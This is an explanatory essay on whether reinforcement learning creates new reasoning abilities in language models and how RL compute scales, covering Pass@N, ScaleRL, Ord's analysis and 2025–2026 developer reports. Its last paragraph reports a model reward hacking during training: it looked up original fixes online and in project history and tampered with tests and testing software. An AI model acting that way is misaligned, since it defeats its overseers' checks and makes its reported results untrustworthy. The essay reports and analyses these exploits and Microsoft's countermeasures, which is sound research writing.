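A rise in Pass@1 cannot settle whether RL creates abilities. A model that goes from 5% to 80% may have learned something, or may now do reliably what it used to do occasionally. Pass@N, the share of problems solved at least once in N attempts, helps to separate the two. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem at each attempt, its chance of solving it within N attempts is

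$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

If a model solves a problem in only 0.3% of attempts, it has a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts. Sampling many times therefore reveals abilities that are present but rarely produce a correct answer.

RL can raise Pass@1 and lower Pass@N at the same time. For example, a base model that solves one problem 20% of the time and another 0.5% of the time has an average Pass@1 of about 10% and an average Pass@1,024 of over 99%. If RL raises the success rate to 90% on the easier problem and lowers it to zero on the harder one, Pass@1 rises to 45% while Pass@1,024 falls to 50%.

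In April 2025, Yue and colleagues found this pattern in practice. RL-trained models beat their base models when N was small, but the base models overtook them when N was large. Many readers took this as evidence that RL adds nothing new and even narrows what a model can do. In May, Liu and colleagues replied with ProRL, a study in which they trained a model with RL for much longer and the range of problems it could solve grew.

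In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found both effects in one set of experiments. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps of GRPO, with 8,192 rollouts per step. The most common result, especially in mathematics, was a higher Pass@1 with a lower Pass@1,024. But on BoxNet, a reasoning task that the base model rarely solved, Pass@1,024 rose for both models. Qwen's rose from 34.0% to 51.0%, and its Pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9%. Gemma's Pass@1 fell.

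The training data mattered too. On CodeContests, a set of programming problems, Qwen's Pass@1,024 rose or fell depending on whether the team trained it on mathematics alone or added 5,000 coding problems. RL therefore does not always lower Pass@N.

Mathematics scores at large N also need some caution, because some of a base model's apparent breadth on tests like AIME may be luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time.

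Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies, or "routes", that Qwen used before and after RL. They collected 16 answers from each version to each of 240 questions and used a language model to sort the answers by route. The average number of routes per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the answers after RL followed a route that did not appear in any of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. In one programming problem, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the 16 answers after RL used a faster binary search.

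Those routes need not have been new to the model, because a strategy that the base model uses 2% of the time has a 72% chance of being absent from 16 samples. Cheng and colleagues' theory assumes no new strategies. It treats an answer as a choice of strategy followed by its execution. In the idealised case, RL keeps only the strategies that the training problems support best, and preserves the base model's relative preferences among them. If a base model uses one of these strategies 1% of the time and another 0.1% of the time, and RL suppresses everything else, the two end up at about 91% and 9%. Problems that need either strategy become far easier and problems that need a suppressed one become unsolvable, so Pass@N can rise or fall depending on which problems are in the test.

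### Selection can still reward more compute

At least for runs of this size, the results from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Cheng and colleagues fit fairly well with the claim that RL selects among abilities the base model already has. Arguments about R1 often merge this claim with a second one, that spending more on RL would bring little, but the second does not follow from the first.

Finding a rare ability takes compute. At a success rate of 15%, a model produces a correct answer about once in seven rollouts. At 0.1%, it takes about a thousand, and only 1.6% of 16-rollout groups contain a success for GRPO to learn from. A small run therefore mostly strengthens what the model already does fairly often, while a larger one can reach abilities that the small run never sampled. Further progress may need more and more compute, since an ability ten times as rare takes ten times as many rollouts to find.

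Small improvements at each step also compound over a long solution. If a problem takes 60 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, independently of the others, it will solve the whole problem about once in two billion attempts. If RL raises the success rate at each step to 99%, the model will solve it 55% of the time. Although the base model could already do each step, no realistic Pass@N test would have found the full solution, so for practical purposes the ability to solve the whole problem was not "already in the base model."

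A high Pass@N is not much use to someone who does not know which answer is right. DeepSeek found that taking the most common of 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score on AIME 2024 only from 9.3% to 13.4%. Users mostly want training to make the right answer the usual one, even if the model could already produce it occasionally.

Returns could still fall for other reasons, such as a shortage of hard questions that a program can mark, or a model losing strategies it needs for later problems. Alibaba's RL stage was short, but the company still saw room for gains from RL. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* ends with a plan to spend more compute on it, especially for agents that learn from the results of their own actions.

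## May 2025 to late 2026: what happened as RL compute grew

### The case for headroom

Shortly after R1's release, Dario Amodei argued in an essay that RL for reasoning was still "very early on the scaling curve". Every company was spending little on it, he wrote, and raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million was enough to bring huge gains. Companies were already working to increase their spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and more. The $294,000 DeepSeek spent on R1 turned out to fall within Amodei's range of $100,000 to $1 million.

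In May 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI tried to work out how long the growth in RL compute could last. OpenAI had presented a chart showing that it trained its new model o3 with ten times the compute of o1, released four months earlier. The presenters did not say what kind of compute the chart measured, but it was almost certainly RL compute. The earliest version of o1 on the chart had 10,000 times less compute than o3 and still solved about a quarter of the AIME problems, which it could not have done with 10,000 times less pre-training.

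OpenAI gave no absolute figure for either model, so the analysis used Erdil's estimate for R1, 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The largest training runs of any kind exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP at the time. If RL compute kept growing tenfold every three to five months, it would reach that level within about a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year.

DeepSeek's later disclosures put R1-Zero's run nearer 10²² FLOP. The table repeats the arithmetic from that baseline, as an illustration only.

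| Starting RL compute (FLOP) | Tenfold steps to 10²⁶ | Time at 3 to 5 months a step |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²³ | 2.2 | 7 to 11 months |
| 10²² | 4.0 | 12 to 20 months |

The lower baseline adds room for nearly two more tenfold increases, but measuring in chip time removes some of that room because R1-Zero used its chips inefficiently. Pre-training with 10²⁶ FLOP at V3's efficiency would take about 85 million H800 hours, some 840 times what R1-Zero used, or just under three tenfold increases. The baseline is also DeepSeek's, and OpenAI may have used far more compute on o1.

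### Ord's case that returns are slow

In November 2025, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that increasing RL compute improves performance rather little. He started from two charts that OpenAI had published with o1. A hundredfold increase in inference, the compute a model uses while answering, raised the AIME score from roughly 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is about half as steep on a logarithmic scale, so a tenfold increase in RL compute improves the score about as much as a roughly threefold (√10) increase in inference.

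OpenAI's later charts fitted this pattern. Across o1 and o3, a 10,000-fold increase in RL raised the AIME score from about 26% to 88%. At equal performance, o3 needed about a third as many tokens as o1. GPT-5 in turn needed about a third as many as o3 on two other benchmarks. That would fit another tenfold increase in RL, but OpenAI had not said how much RL GPT-5 received.

Ord accepted that RL had been good value so far because spending on it started from almost nothing. Ten times the RL spending would have raised the combined cost of V3 and R1 from $5.9 million to $8.5 million, an increase of less than half. Another tenfold increase in RL spending would have brought the total to $35 million. Once RL costs as much as pre-training, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total training cost by 5.5. Ord expected one or two more jumps from RL before it stopped being cheap. He expected further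 gains to come mostly from longer answers, which developers pay for every time the model is used.

Commenters on the essay objected that RL and inference are not interchangeable. They argued that extra thinking time helps a given model only up to a plateau, and that RL raises the plateau. Ord agreed that RL makes longer reasoning useful, and thought this was most of its benefit. On that view, the two are complements, and the exchange rate between them is a poor guide to how much scaling both can improve performance.

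Another objection was that rollouts may get longer as training continues. If their length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of the steps, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. That alone would halve the slope, though training that keeps rollouts short might recover some of the loss.

Ord estimated that matching a 100-fold increase in pre-training compute, roughly the jump from one GPT generation to the next, would take a million times more RL compute. This is his most dramatic figure and his least secure, because it combines his own exchange rate with a separate rule of thumb about inference and pre-training, and extrapolates both well beyond the data.

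### ScaleRL: predicting a long run from its first half

Ord had to read slopes off companies' charts. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured them directly that October, in a study at Meta that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of 53,000 mathematics problems, holding back 1,000 for testing. Every 100 steps they recorded the pass rate on the held-back problems, and they fitted the results to a sigmoid, or S-shaped, curve:

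$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and R_C is the pass rate after C GPU-hours. A is the ceiling the curve approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs.

With B = 1, the model has made 50% of its total gain at the midpoint compute, 91% at ten times that compute and 99% at 100 times. The first tenfold increase past the midpoint therefore adds 41% of the total gain, and the second adds 8%. With a larger B, performance rises over a narrower range of compute and levels off more abruptly.

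The main test was a run of 100,000 GPU-hours. Using the first 50,000, minus the noisy opening stretch, the team estimated a pass-rate ceiling of 0.645, a midpoint of 10,909 GPU-hours and an exponent of 1.70. The second half of the run followed the predicted curve closely. But by the formula, the model had made 93% of its total possible gain by the halfway point and 98% by the end, so the second half tested only a nearly flat part of the curve. The test still ruled out a power law, the simpler curve usually used for pre-training, which predicted an eventual pass rate of 100% when fitted to the same data.

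The ceiling is specific to one model, one set of problems and one recipe, and several changes raised it. Allowing rollouts of about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the estimated ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645. A larger mixture-of-experts model, Llama 4 Scout, had a ceiling of 0.710 and outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute.

One of the largest improvements came from more precise arithmetic. The software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. These differences affect training through the ratio ρ in the RL objective. MiniMax had introduced a fix, which was to compute the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers in both programs. This raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The gain depends on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues removed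 the fix from their finished recipe, ScaleRL, the 8-billion-parameter model did about as well.

A recipe modelled on DeepSeek's GRPO became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as a growing share of rollouts hit the length limit before finishing. ScaleRL kept that share below 5% for most of training, partly by interrupting long reasoning and telling the model to answer. It also let some chips keep generating rollouts while others updated the model, which cut the idle time that had slowed R1-Zero.

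DeepSeek's R1-Zero was a far larger model with a much higher length limit, and it improved through 10,400 steps, so this comparison does not show that its run was close to collapse. But someone who extended the GRPO recipe on the smaller model could easily have mistaken a fault in the recipe for the limit of RL.

### Longer runs and the shape of the curve

In 2026, developers reported steady gains from longer RL runs. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), published in April, showed that the new model's accuracy on its training problems rose linearly with the logarithm of RL steps. Both Pass@1 and Pass@16 rose, and accuracy also improved on problems outside the training set. Meta gave the number of steps but no FLOP or GPU-hours, and each step takes more compute if rollouts lengthen.

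Muse Spark is also relevant to Ord's claim that RL gains require longer answers. Meta penalised thinking time during RL. On some tests, including AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and then improved again as its answers lengthened.

In June, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) described RL that continued for thousands of steps, again with roughly log-linear gains. The model has a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion per token. Like R1-Zero, it began RL without having seen worked examples of reasoning. Microsoft also tried to remove AI-written text from the pre-training data, so the model is a better test than V3-Base of whether RL can produce reasoning without another model's help. The finished model solved 97% of the AIME 2025 problems, compared with 75% for R1.

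Gains that follow a straight line on such a chart may still have a ceiling, because the middle of a sigmoid is also nearly straight. With B = 1, a line tangent to the sigmoid at its midpoint reaches 77% of the total gain at three times the midpoint compute, while the sigmoid reaches 75%, a difference that noise could easily hide. At ten times the midpoint compute, the line reaches 108%, which is impossible, and the sigmoid reaches 91%.

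In October, Cheng and colleagues fitted both curves to the first 200 steps of two RL runs. Both matched the data almost perfectly. They then continued the runs to step 350, nearly twice the compute. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line. The run on mathematics and code levelled off, as the sigmoid predicted, and the line increasingly overestimated its scores. Predictions were less reliable for coding and planning tests than for mathematics. Even a very good fit to a short run therefore doesn't show whether the next tenfold increase in compute will be worthwhile.

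The base model affects the slope as well as the starting point. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this in chess, where they could afford to vary both stages. They pre-trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning and ran GRPO on puzzles with a single correct line of play. They summarised the results as

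$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,(\log_{10} C_{RL} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}})$$

L is the pre-training loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts held-out games, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount of RL compute. The function f gives the score at C_ref, which rises as the loss falls. The function g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, which grows with the number of pre-training tokens T and, more weakly, with model size N. A better base model thus scores higher after the same amount of RL and gains more from each further tenfold increase. A smaller experiment on mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter language model showed the same pattern.

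The best split of compute between pre-training and RL also shifted towards RL as budgets grew. For the 20-million-parameter model, RL's share of compute in the best-performing runs rose from 5% to 32%. Shen and colleagues' fitted law gives shares of 20% to 28% for models of 50 million to 680 million parameters. R1-Zero's RL used about 0.4% as many FLOP as V3's pre-training. This is only weak evidence that RL compute had a lot of room to grow, because V3's pre-training was about 50,000 times larger than the largest in the chess experiments.

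### How much RL developers used

The published figures suggest that RL's share of training compute grew substantially after R1, though few companies gave amounts that outsiders can compare. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and a chart in the launch video suggested that xAI had used about as much compute for RL as for pre-training. Ord thought in November that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close.

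DeepSeek itself increased its post-training spending more gradually. Its December 2025 report on V3.2 put the post-training budget at more than 10% of the cost of pre-training, compared with about 5% for R1. Post-training includes all training after the base model, so RL alone may have cost less.

In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had each used under 10²⁶ operations. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported his statement in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). McCandlish clarified that this includes RL, as the LessWrong user backslashN noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). The largest models may have used more, since he was describing only most of the models.

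The limit on total compute is also an upper limit on RL compute, so RL for those models used less than about 10,000 times R1-Zero's compute, and possibly far less. The limit also means that several leading models of 2026 stayed below the level that Epoch AI had taken as the frontier in May 2025. Capabilities kept advancing without the amount of RL compute that a simple extrapolation of tenfold steps would have required.

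In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), gave evidence that much of the progress happens after pre-training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pre-training loss, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of general capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 also had equal losses and scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3, which should mean a stronger base model, but it scored 137 and o3 scored 149. These gaps include the benefit of longer thinking at test time, so they do not isolate the effect of RL, but they are evidence against the idea that the base model determines nearly all of a model's capability.

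### Limits other than compute

More chips do not help if a model runs out of useful problems. With GRPO, a problem is useful only while the model sometimes but not always solves it. Microsoft AI first sampled 16 answers to each problem and dropped problems where fewer than 5% or more than 80% of the answers were correct. It then sampled up to 128 answers to each remaining problem and kept those where between 10% and 80% were correct. As a model improves, more problems become too easy, and developers have to find harder ones that a program can still check.

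Microsoft's mathematics and science set held more than 5 million problems, but only about 550,000 were in its most challenging portion. Software tasks were harder to collect. The company started with 102 million proposed code changes on GitHub and found 4.87 million linked to a description of the problem they fixed. Software agents built a working test environment for 2.08 million of these. Microsoft kept the 265,617 whose tests failed before the fix, passed after it and gave consistent results. That is over 30 times the 8,000 bug fixes in R1-Zero's training set.

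Each software task also takes a long time to run. The model reads files, edits code and runs commands over many turns in its own isolated copy of the project, and then the tests have to run. Microsoft continued training while slow rollouts finished, so the model had changed by the time they were done. Microsoft discarded any rollout from a version more than 40 updates old. The longest rollouts, usually on the hardest problems, were the most likely to be out of date.

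Long runs can also fail. Several of Microsoft's early runs collapsed as small numerical errors accumulated, and going back to an earlier checkpoint often did not help because the damage had begun before performance visibly dropped. The team instead fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on about a million good solutions from the failed run and resumed RL from there. Avoiding such failures takes experiments, and in 2025 Epoch AI listed the cost of experiments among the things that might limit scaling. In the ScaleRL study, the 100,000 GPU-hour run used less than a quarter of the total compute.

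Even a reward based on running code can be exploited. Microsoft caught its model searching the internet and the project's stored history for the original fix, and tampering with the tests. Its engineers restricted network access, deleted later history and restored the test files before grading. Some exploits still worked, such as altering the testing software, so the company used other language models to watch for them and kept strengthening its checks.
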